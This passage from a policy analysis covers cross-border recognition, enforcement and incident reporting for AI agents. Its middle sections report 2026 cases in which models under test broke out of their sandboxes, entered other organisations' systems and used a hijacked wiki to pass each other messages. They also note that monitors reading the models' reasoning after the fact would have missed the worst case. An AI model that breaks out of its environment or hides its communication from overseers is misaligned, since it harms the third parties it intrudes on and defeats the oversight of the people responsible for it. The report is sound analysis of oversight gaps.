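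### Whole systems will need a credible supervisor

A host country that accepts a whole foreign system gives up most of its own checks. If the purchasing agent from the earlier example caused harm in Japan, the Japanese authorities would have to rely on American authorities to make its provider act. A supervisor without enforcement powers couldn't do that, and one that takes orders from the government might not act against a company the government favours. Japan therefore has good reason to examine the supervisor's powers and independence before accepting the system.

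European privacy law supports this. Bacchus and colleagues note that the EU wants enforcement bodies to be independent of the executive to prevent abuses of power, and the lack of an independent remedy was one reason the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield.

But governments have other reasons to accept a system. The European Commission has admitted that political and economic factors influence its approach to data flows, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows*. Duball reported that the officials in charge of the EU-US framework saw no threat to it when the US Supreme Court let the President dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

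This is serious evidence against the simple form of the prediction. A more defensible version is that a supervisor's independence affects how long acceptance lasts, provided a court can review the decision to accept. The Commission approved two American arrangements that the Court of Justice later struck down. A government that no court can overrule could accept a weak supervisor for as long as it liked.

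If supervisors do matter, few national systems will qualify for recognition soon. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, just over 40% had relatively stable arrangements for independent verification and ongoing compliance reviews. About a third had such arrangements for managing agents' permissions, assigning responsibility and tracing what agents did.

### Voluntary certificates will spread slowly without legal effect

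A company will pay for certification only if it can't get the same benefit more cheaply. The Global CBPR certificate has legal effect in few countries, and it has attracted far fewer companies than the EU-US framework, which gives its members free access to European data. Bacchus and colleagues add that systems built on private certifiers may leave nobody with an incentive to enforce the rules, which would make a certificate less useful to customers too.

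*Position* describes a good counterexample, the software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It became a de facto requirement for software suppliers through a US executive order and later government purchasing rules, without any treaty. Something similar could happen with agents. If a large government or a payment network refused to deal with uncertified agents, most providers would get them certified even if no law required it.

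The prediction should therefore be broader: certificates will spread slowly unless an institution that companies depend on requires them. This could be a legislature or a credit card company. Even wide use wouldn't amount to recognition across borders, since Japan could ignore a certificate that every American agency required.

### Countries will accept test reports before rules

Accepting an American test report is a smaller concession for Japan than accepting American rules, because Japanese rules still apply. In product trade, governments have accepted foreign test reports far more often than foreign rules.

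Privacy law shows the opposite pattern. The EU approves whole foreign systems, while few countries accept the CBPR certificate as a basis for transfers. One likely reason is that the Commission has to judge a country's legal system itself, because a laboratory can't test privacy law. Product trade is the better guide on this point for AI agents, since they can be tested in a laboratory.

The main objection is that laboratories need an agreed test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on how to document the argument that a system is safe, warns that results from adversarial tests and benchmarks are hard to verify or reproduce because the methods aren't standardised. The government institutes that tested agents together also had trouble agreeing on what counted as a pass.

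This objection is strong for tests of behaviour, such as whether the purchasing agent asks about unusual orders, but weak for tests of controls outside the model, such as a spending cap, because those tests are easy to repeat. Countries will probably accept reports on those controls first, and reports on behaviour only once testing methods improve.

### Like-minded countries will form overlapping groups

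Each agreement takes staff and often years of talks, so governments tend to start with countries they trust and trade with. Most governments have several such partners with different rules, so they end up in several groups. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Canada, Japan, South Korea and the UK all have EU adequacy decisions and have also joined the Global CBPR system, though the UK only as an associate.

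Bacchus and colleagues describe the many overlapping digital trade agreements as a "digital noodle bowl". Few agreements besides the one between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore are open to new members. Bacchus and colleagues warn that poorer countries may have to choose between following other countries' rules and missing out on new technology.

A country's membership of two groups does not make those groups recognise each other's rules. Japan, for example, has to keep its CBPR and EU arrangements separate. Similarly, if Japan accepted an agent that a European authority had assessed, Japan's other partners would still have to decide whether to accept it.

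A worldwide body could prove this prediction wrong. *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is setting up a focus group to keep agents identifiable and under human control. China, the United States and most other countries belong to the ITU, so countries on both sides of the political divide could adopt a standard developed there.

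The US and China, however, have been diverging on data policy. A US rule from December 2024 restricts transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive data to six "countries of concern", including China, which had announced its own global initiative on data flows a month earlier.

### Will identity checks stop at the rule-of-law boundary?

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, the July 2026 paper on China's identity system, predicts more specifically that the agent economy will split between countries with strong rule of law and countries without it. Suppose an agent registered in a country with strong rule of law deals with an agent registered in a country without it, and the second country's police ask the first country to name its agent's owner. The paper argues that the first country must refuse unless the request meets its own standards of due process, and that this will cause the split. It proposes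 to test the prediction by watching which countries sign recognition agreements for agent identities.

The paper's main authors work for organisations that built or operate the system, and the first author has a commercial interest in it. This is a reason to be cautious about their praise of the system, but less of a reason to doubt this prediction, because it limits where their own system could be used.

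Even if the argument is right about what a country should do, the country may not do it. The Commission's record with the United States shows that a government may overlook weaknesses in an important trading partner's laws.

Countries can also separate checking a credential from tracing an owner. A German supplier could accept a Chinese credential as proof that an agent has a verified owner, even if Germany never answered a tracing request from China. Some suppliers would accept the risk of trading without cross-border tracing for a small order, so ordinary business might continue even if tracing stopped at the border.

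The proposed test also makes it hard to separate causes. If the EU and China never recognised each other's agent identities, the reason could be distrust of courts or trade rivalry. Allies whose courts differ greatly in independence would provide a better test. If they signed full agreements that included tracing, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

### Accepted arrangements will need review dates

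An authority accepts a foreign system as it stands on a given day, and elections, court rulings and new laws can then change it. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the July 2023 approval of the American framework. Less than ten months later, the Supreme Court ruling described in Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* ended the FTC's independence from the President. A fixed review date would at least make somebody look at the system again. The paper on China's identity system similarly recommends periodic reviews and expiry dates for the government's power to trace agents.

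But a deadline can also end a sound arrangement if renewal is delayed, which the Commission avoided in the British case only by granting an extension. Safe Harbor lasted many years without an expiry date, so an arrangement can survive without one. The claim that arrangements "need" review dates is partly advice, but evidence can test whether arrangements without them end more abruptly, as both earlier American ones did.

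The table gives an observation that would count against each prediction.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Accepting a whole system depends on an independent supervisor that can enforce | Several countries accept systems whose supervisors take government orders, and the decisions survive court challenges |
| Voluntary certificates spread slowly without legal effect | Thousands of companies get one within a few years, though no law, large buyer or payment network demands it |
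| Countries accept test reports before rules | The first agreements on agents accept foreign rules while the host country still repeats the tests |
| Like-minded countries form overlapping groups | The first widely used scheme includes China, the EU and the United States |
| Arrangements need review dates | Those without dates last as long as those with them, and end no more abruptly |

### How agents differ from data transfers

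When a data transfer begins, the person at risk and the company responsible are usually in the same country. If the German manufacturer sends its buyers' names abroad, a German regulator can order it to stop. With an agent, the people at risk may be in Japan while the deployer is in Germany. No Japanese exporter has checked the arrangement beforehand, and possibly nobody in Japan chose to bring the agent in.

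*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority, under which the organisation that deploys an agent remains legally responsible for the agent's data processing even when the agent acts autonomously. The Dutch authority took a similar view that month. But a Japanese victim benefits from this responsibility only if a European authority acts, which strengthens the prediction about supervisors.

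The lack of an exporter also weakens the prediction about certificates. Japanese banks, websites and suppliers can decide which agents to let in, and they may demand a certificate before any law requires one.

A second difference is that agents change much faster than legal systems. *Position* compares AI certification with ISO 27001, a security standard that helped companies put the GDPR into practice. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security, while a certificate for an AI system has to cover how the system behaves, including with prompts that no tester tried. The pace of change strengthens the case for reviews but makes fixed dates less useful, since adequacy decisions need a review only every four years, while a provider might update its agent every week. *Position* suggests withdrawing a certificate when monitoring data diverge from the certified values, which would suit agents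 better than fixed dates. Frequent updates also weaken the prediction about test reports, because a host country can't rely on a report for long.

Agents can also harm people who have never dealt with the deployer. A badly configured purchasing agent could overload a small Japanese company's ordering system with requests, even if the German manufacturer had never bought anything from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harm may occur in a different country from the one where a system was built. Data protection also covers people outside the contract, since the manufacturer's buyers never signed the clauses that protect their names. But the manufacturer knows whose names it is sending, whereas nobody can list in advance everyone an agent might harm.

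Under the Chinese identity system, victims would have to persuade the authorities to trace the agent's owner. The prediction about supervisors is therefore stronger for agents than for data. The claim that certificates need legal effect is also stronger for agents, because customers pay for certificates mainly to protect themselves and have little reason to pay for strangers' safety.

Testing is the one difference that makes recognition easier. A laboratory can put an agent through 300 trials, which nobody can do with a legal system, and can also check how the agent is set up. For example, the "rule of 2" in the Spanish guidance says that an agent shouldn't do all three of these things without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action that affects individuals. An assessor could check much of this from the agent's permissions.

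This strengthens the prediction about test reports and weakens those about supervisors and like-minded groups. Japan could accept a result from a country it distrusts if its own laboratory could repeat the test. A signed report alone wouldn't be enough. *Position* explains that a signature can show that nobody altered the reported figures, but not that the test was representative, and therefore proposes that independent auditors rerun the evaluation on the same data.

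### What other technologies add

Outside privacy, Faveri and colleagues drew four lessons for CEIMIA, an AI centre in Montreal, from nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the internet.

They recommend frameworks that can adapt. The EU's 2007 INSPIRE directive required countries to share environmental data in formats designed for static datasets, so the Netherlands had to build costly software to include live air quality readings. This also supports the prediction about reviews. The privacy arrangements failed over law and politics, while INSPIRE fell behind the technology, and agents are exposed to both problems.

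Precedents outside data protection also show the value of agreeing early on definitions and measurements, which is the most useful lesson they add to the privacy record. In 1865, 20 countries agreed on common telegraph standards before incompatible systems had become entrenched. In 2011, the European Commission defined a nanomaterial as one in which at least half of the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres, but laboratories still classified identical materials differently because they measured them in different ways. A project called NanoDefine then compared more than 40 techniques and developed validated procedures. Countries could similarly agree on what "asks for approval" means and still get different results for the same AI agent if they test it differently.

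Faveri and colleagues also advise building in verification instead of relying on trust. The telegraph network depended on cooperation, which collapsed in the First World War when Britain cut Germany's undersea cables. After the Snowden revelations, the industry moved towards systems that check every connection.

After the Snowden disclosures, engineers tried to make trust unnecessary, while the Court of Justice asked whether people had a legal remedy against surveillance. AI agents will probably need both approaches, because software can verify that an agent stayed within a spending cap, but victims would still need a legal remedy to get compensation.

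The last lesson is that technical experts and regulators should work together. Faveri and colleagues say the internet's core protocols, TCP/IP, beat a more formal rival because engineers tested and refined them in practice. They also mention early adoption and purchasing by the US government, which fits the broader version of the prediction about certificates.

Four selected cases can't show how often these lessons hold. Two of them, NanoDefine and INSPIRE, took place mainly within the EU, which has a common legislature and court. Countries without those institutions would find the same cooperation harder.

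### Could technical standards make legal recognition less important?

Agents' payments for everyday purchases could probably become standardised without a global body. Bacchus and colleagues note that the contracts connecting internet networks did. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, describes an effort to simplify agents' payments while keeping strong safeguards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, calls for open standards that let an agent prove that a person authorised a transaction and set its limits.

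If the purchasing agent could prove this and the bank guaranteed payment, the Japanese supplier would have little reason to care whether Japan recognised an American assessment. Supporters of technical standards are right that private acceptance may be enough for most transactions, and it could arrive years before any treaty.

But technical standards can be national too. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that a Chinese national standard includes a unified identity system for agents. If other countries adopted a different system, companies would need software to translate between the two. Faveri and colleagues conclude that technical standards alone can't reconcile incompatible national requirements.

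The standard could also be too low. Bacchus and colleagues warn that a common technical minimum for data governance could hold everyone to the lowest level that all parties accept. The same could happen with agents if, for example, the only limit every payment company accepted was a very high spending cap.

Even *Position*, which makes the fullest case for technical standards, presents them as a complement to law. In its own example, a company with an ISO 27001 certificate still needs a separate legal basis to send personal data out of the EU.

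Legal recognition will matter most where a private agreement can't settle the question. A hospital can't waive a legally required safety assessment just because its supplier's agent uses the right protocol. The small company whose ordering system the agent overloaded has no contract with the deployer or the payment network, so it would need a court or regulator with jurisdiction over one of them.

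## Where do differing rules weaken oversight of agents?

Oversight of a company that works across borders can fail in four ways. There may be no authority that can enforce a decision against the company. Investigators may be unable to get the evidence they need. An incident may be reported to one authority but not to the others affected. The company may also choose the country that supervises it least. The clearest evidence of the enforcement problem comes from privacy law, while the problems with getting evidence and reporting incidents showed up in 2026, when AI models under test got into other companies' systems. There is little evidence so far that developers of agents choose lenient countries.

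Recognition can also create a problem, because a host country that relies on the home country's checks inherits any mistakes in them.

### A fine that Clearview AI didn't pay

Clearview AI, an American company, collected pictures of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. The GDPR can apply to foreign companies that track people in the EU. On that basis, Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million in February 2022 and banned it from collecting more data, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022).

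Three years later Clearview had neither paid nor deleted the data. Guido Scorza, a commissioner at the Italian authority, told a 2025 conference that the company never responded to the authority's notice of the decision. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he blamed the lack of an international convention that would allow an Italian decision to be enforced against an American company. In April 2025 he hoped the FTC would officially notify Clearview, after which a US judge might order it to cooperate, according to Biometric Update.

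Regulators in other countries reached similar conclusions. SecurityWeek notes that Canada's privacy watchdog found Clearview's database illegal in June 2021 and that France ordered the company to delete its data on people in France that December. Regulators in France, Greece and the Netherlands have since each fined Clearview between €20 million and €30.5 million. These authorities largely agree on the law, so harmonising their rules would not help them collect the fines. Clearview has never fully launched operations in Europe, so regulators there have little to seize.

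Fines also go unpaid when the company has an office in the regulator's own country. The IAPP cites a 2024 newspaper investigation that found Ireland's regulator had collected only a small fraction of its fines over five years. Many of the companies it supervises have offices in Dublin, but they can delay payment by challenging decisions in court.

Regulators have done better when the company's home authority took part. In 2015 hackers stole the details of about 36 million accounts from Ashley Madison, a Toronto company's dating site for people seeking affairs. The Canadian and Australian privacy commissioners investigated together under an APEC cooperation arrangement. In 2016 they reported that the site had weak security and displayed a made-up security award on its home page, and the company made binding commitments to both regulators. It also agreed to pay $1.6 million to settle a related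 case with the FTC and several US states.

Australia alone would have struggled to make a Toronto company open its files, but Canada had authority over the company. The Italian regulator was still looking for an American partner three years after its decision. One good case and one bad one can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a host country needs the home authority's help more than other host countries' agreement.

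### Which law covered the 2026 break-ins?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini also accessed three companies' systems during a test.

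Two other cases involving OpenAI's agents were less serious. In one, the agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it to leave one another messages. In the other, they accessed RubyGems, a public software registry. Outside researchers say the agents looked for a security flaw there. OpenAI says it could not confirm this and that the agents did harmless tasks.

Laws about products on sale are hard to apply to the break-ins, because no customer had deployed the models and the victims had no part in the tests.

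#### Who had to be told?

The EU has the clearest reporting duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that signatories must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

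Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from catastrophic risks and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The break-ins probably fall outside all these categories.

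| Incident | How it came to light | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it | Yes |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Outside researchers found it | Yes, according to the Commission, which would not give the date |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | Outside researchers found it | None by 18 September |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Anthropic searched its records | Its July announcement mentions none |

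The sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the hijacking of a German wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that it did not. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson had confirmed eleven days earlier that OpenAI had filed a report. The confirmation is the better evidence because it comes from a named official.

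The missing date matters because the agents used the wiki in the spring and OpenAI confirmed the incident only on 5 September. It is also unclear which deadline applied, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, and the code has no obvious category for a model that merely behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

#### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

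The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But the Commission told Soares that the Act's duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her there is no clear consensus on this. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a provider puts something on the market.

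These positions are easier to reconcile for a model that later goes on sale, since its life as a product includes its testing, than for one that never does. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that it never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) treats that incident as reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

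Three of Anthropic's four incidents involved models, or early versions of models, that it later released, and the other involved an internal research model. If the Act covers testing only for models that reach the market, the AI Office could investigate those three break-ins but not the other, although the victims would see no difference.

The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in June that the Act does not need updating for agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The break-ins are now testing that view. Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, restrict or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. All the known OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened before that date, so the companies might have another argument against a fine.

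*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument may avoid the research exemption because it concerns the provider's duty to manage risk, not whether the test itself was lawful.

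Data protection law might also apply. In one incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. If those rows included personal data covered by the GDPR, the company had to notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. However, the first two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins, so the 72 hours would have started only when Anthropic told them on 27 July, although the earliest of those break-ins dated from April.

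### Evidence the investigator can't reach

Most of the evidence about what the models did was in the developers' records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs and later some 481 million transcripts, which no authority could have done without its cooperation. In its October requests, the Commission was still trying to find out whether the break-ins had affected any organisation in the EU.

A private reviewer may have had better access than the regulator, at least at first. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's contract with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The contract lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. But METR can't fine anyone, and its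 access depends on Anthropic's consent.

European officials had been in a similar position in May 2026, when their access to the newest models depended on what each company offered. A news report carried by KFGO quoted an official as saying that OpenAI had offered access and that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Powers that began in August let the AI Office demand access. They should work on companies that want to sell in Europe, but the Clearview case shows how little such powers achieve against a company that can do without the European market.

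A regulator that depends on a developer for evidence also depends on the developer's interpretation of it. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. A regulator that relied on the July account might have treated the break-ins as a configuration error and stopped investigating.

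For the purchasing agent from the earlier example, the evidence would be even more scattered. If the agent flooded a Japanese supplier with orders, the German manufacturer would have the log of the agent's actions, and the American provider might have records of what the model was doing. Some of the data might be on the servers in Singapore. Without foreign help, a Japanese investigator could examine only the evidence held by the supplier.

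### Reports that stop at one authority

Reports under the European code go to the AI Office and national authorities, but not the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A regulator in Japan would not automatically receive a report, even if the victim was Japanese.

California's law has a similar gap. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The list doesn't include foreign authorities, and the public can't obtain the reports under the state's public records law. Large developers must also send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity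 Integration Center*. California could therefore hold relevant information about an internal model while the AI Office was still asking the developer for it.

Reports can also fail to reach some authorities within the EU. Jones Walker, another law firm, describes draft Commission guidance on high-risk AI systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other laws, such as network security law. Under the AI Act, their operators would generally need to report only violations of fundamental rights. If an agent caused an outage at an energy company, the security authority would hear of it but the AI authority might not. The guidance would spare companies from reporting the same event twice, but an AI regulator could miss a pattern across several industries.

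Most countries have no such reports to share. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California has since joined them. A reporting duty also fails if the developer doesn't notice the incident or keeps quiet about it, and it was outside researchers who exposed the wiki and RubyGems cases.

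### Do companies choose the lightest supervision?

The privacy evidence suggests that companies may choose lenient regulators. Many large American technology companies run their European business from Ireland, which makes the Irish regulator their main privacy supervisor. In the Meta case, it proposed no fine, and its European counterparts had to force it to impose one. But Ireland also offers low corporate taxes and an English-speaking workforce, so the companies' location doesn't show that they were looking for a lenient privacy regulator.

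There is no clear case of an AI agent developer moving abroad to escape a safety rule. DeepSeek, the chatbot company, told Italy that it did not have to follow the GDPR, but the company was already based in China. Italy could block the service but do little else.

Companies can also avoid strict rules without moving. A developer can keep its strongest model for internal use, where product rules may not apply, or keep a product out of a market with strict rules. Apple, for example, decided not to launch its Siri AI features in the EU, and European regulators blame the company for that decision. Governments may also relax their rules under pressure. The EU delayed parts of the AI Act, which Axios links to industry complaints about innovation, although the official reason was late preparations.

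Recognition would make it matter more which country assesses an agent. If one successful assessment opened 20 markets, a provider would have good reason to look for the most lenient assessor among them. Host countries would then need a way to stop accepting results from an assessor that passed too many unsafe agents.

### When the host stops checking

Suppose a purchasing agent has 100 faults that could cause harm, and the home country's check finds 80% of them. If the host country accepts the result without doing any checks of its own, 20 faults get through. Now suppose the host runs an independent check that finds half of what the home country missed:

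- one check: 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, so 20% of the faults pass
- two checks: 0.20 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.10, so 10% pass

The second check finds only 10 faults, but it halves the number remaining. A third check of the same quality would leave 5% of the faults, and a fourth 2.5%. Each extra check therefore finds half as many faults as the one before but probably costs about the same.

The benefit shrinks if the two countries use the same tests. Let *s* be the share of the host's tests that the home country has already run, and suppose that repeating a test finds nothing new and that every test is equally useful. The share of faults that pass both checks is then:

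0.20 × [1 − 0.50 × (1 − *s*)]

If half of the tests are the same, 15% of the faults go undetected. If all of the tests are the same, 20% go undetected, and the host pays for a second check that finds no additional faults.

Tests can overlap in ways that are hard to see. Anthropic reports that one outside partner built the test environments involved in all four of its incidents. Two countries that hired the same supplier could end up with the same mistake in their tests, even if they worked independently.

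Two checks can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. Anthropic tried several automatic monitors on its three main incidents. Those that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as a simulation too. Live monitors designed to block such behaviour caught it reliably. A host country would therefore learn more from examining what an agent does than from rereading explanations the home authority has already accepted.

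There is also some evidence that a second look helps. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered the gap in August while collecting records for an outside review by METR. It then found the fourth incident, which dated from January. This is a single case, and Anthropic's much larger search afterwards found no further incidents of similar severity.

Recognition by many countries spreads an error more widely. If ten hosts accept the home country's result, the same 20 faults reach all ten. If each host ran its own independent check, it would still miss about 10 of them, but the chance that all ten hosts would miss a particular fault is only 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, so almost every fault would be found by at least one host. The other countries would benefit only if the one that found the fault told them or the provider fixed it everywhere, so a second check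 is worth much more when authorities share reports.

### The case for some variety

Different rules also let countries learn from one another. One country could require a person to approve every large purchase, while another let a person approve a whole plan at once and a third relied on spending limits. After a year, they could compare losses, delays and how often people rejected an agent's proposals. If all three had adopted the same rule, they might not have discovered that another worked better. But to make the comparison, the countries would have to measure and record incidents in similar ways, even if they kept different rules.

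A strict rule in one country can also improve protection elsewhere. A company may follow the strictest rule everywhere because building separate versions costs more. Governments sometimes do something similar. Japan first removed its six-month exemption for European data, then dropped it for everyone. In September 2026, while the Commission was asking about OpenAI's safety practices, the company announced an internal framework for faster incident reporting. Current and former employees of AI companies were also publicly raising concerns then, so it's hard to say how much European law contributed.

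This effect has limits. Apple kept a product out of the EU and Clearview largely stayed away, so neither had to extend European rules to the rest of its business. A rule that spreads because its home market is large may also be a bad rule, and every country would then repeat the mistake.

The main argument against differing rules is that they take more resources to enforce, and expert staff are the scarcest of these. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe. The Commission said it would need the equivalent of 53 more full-time staff for its new role in supervising AI systems, according to a Council of the EU document. Smaller countries will find it even harder to hire people who can test an agent properly.

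Suppose a full check takes four specialists a month, and 20 countries each check every new version of an agent. Each version would then take 80 specialist-months, enough to occupy all 40 of the AI Office's safety staff for two months. A home check followed by two independent host checks would take 12 specialist-months and, at the earlier detection rates, 5% of faults would go undetected. Further checks would find more faults, but if the provider updated the agent every week, the results would be out of date before the specialists had finished.

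Countries could save still more time by repeating only the tests whose results are likely to differ. Retesting a spending cap adds little, because a payment system that blocked an order of 10,001 euros in the United States will almost certainly block it in Japan. Results from tests of the agent's behaviour vary much more with the language, the task and the laboratory's setup. Japan could accept the American result on the cap and have its own specialists test how the agent handles a Japanese supplier's unusual terms.
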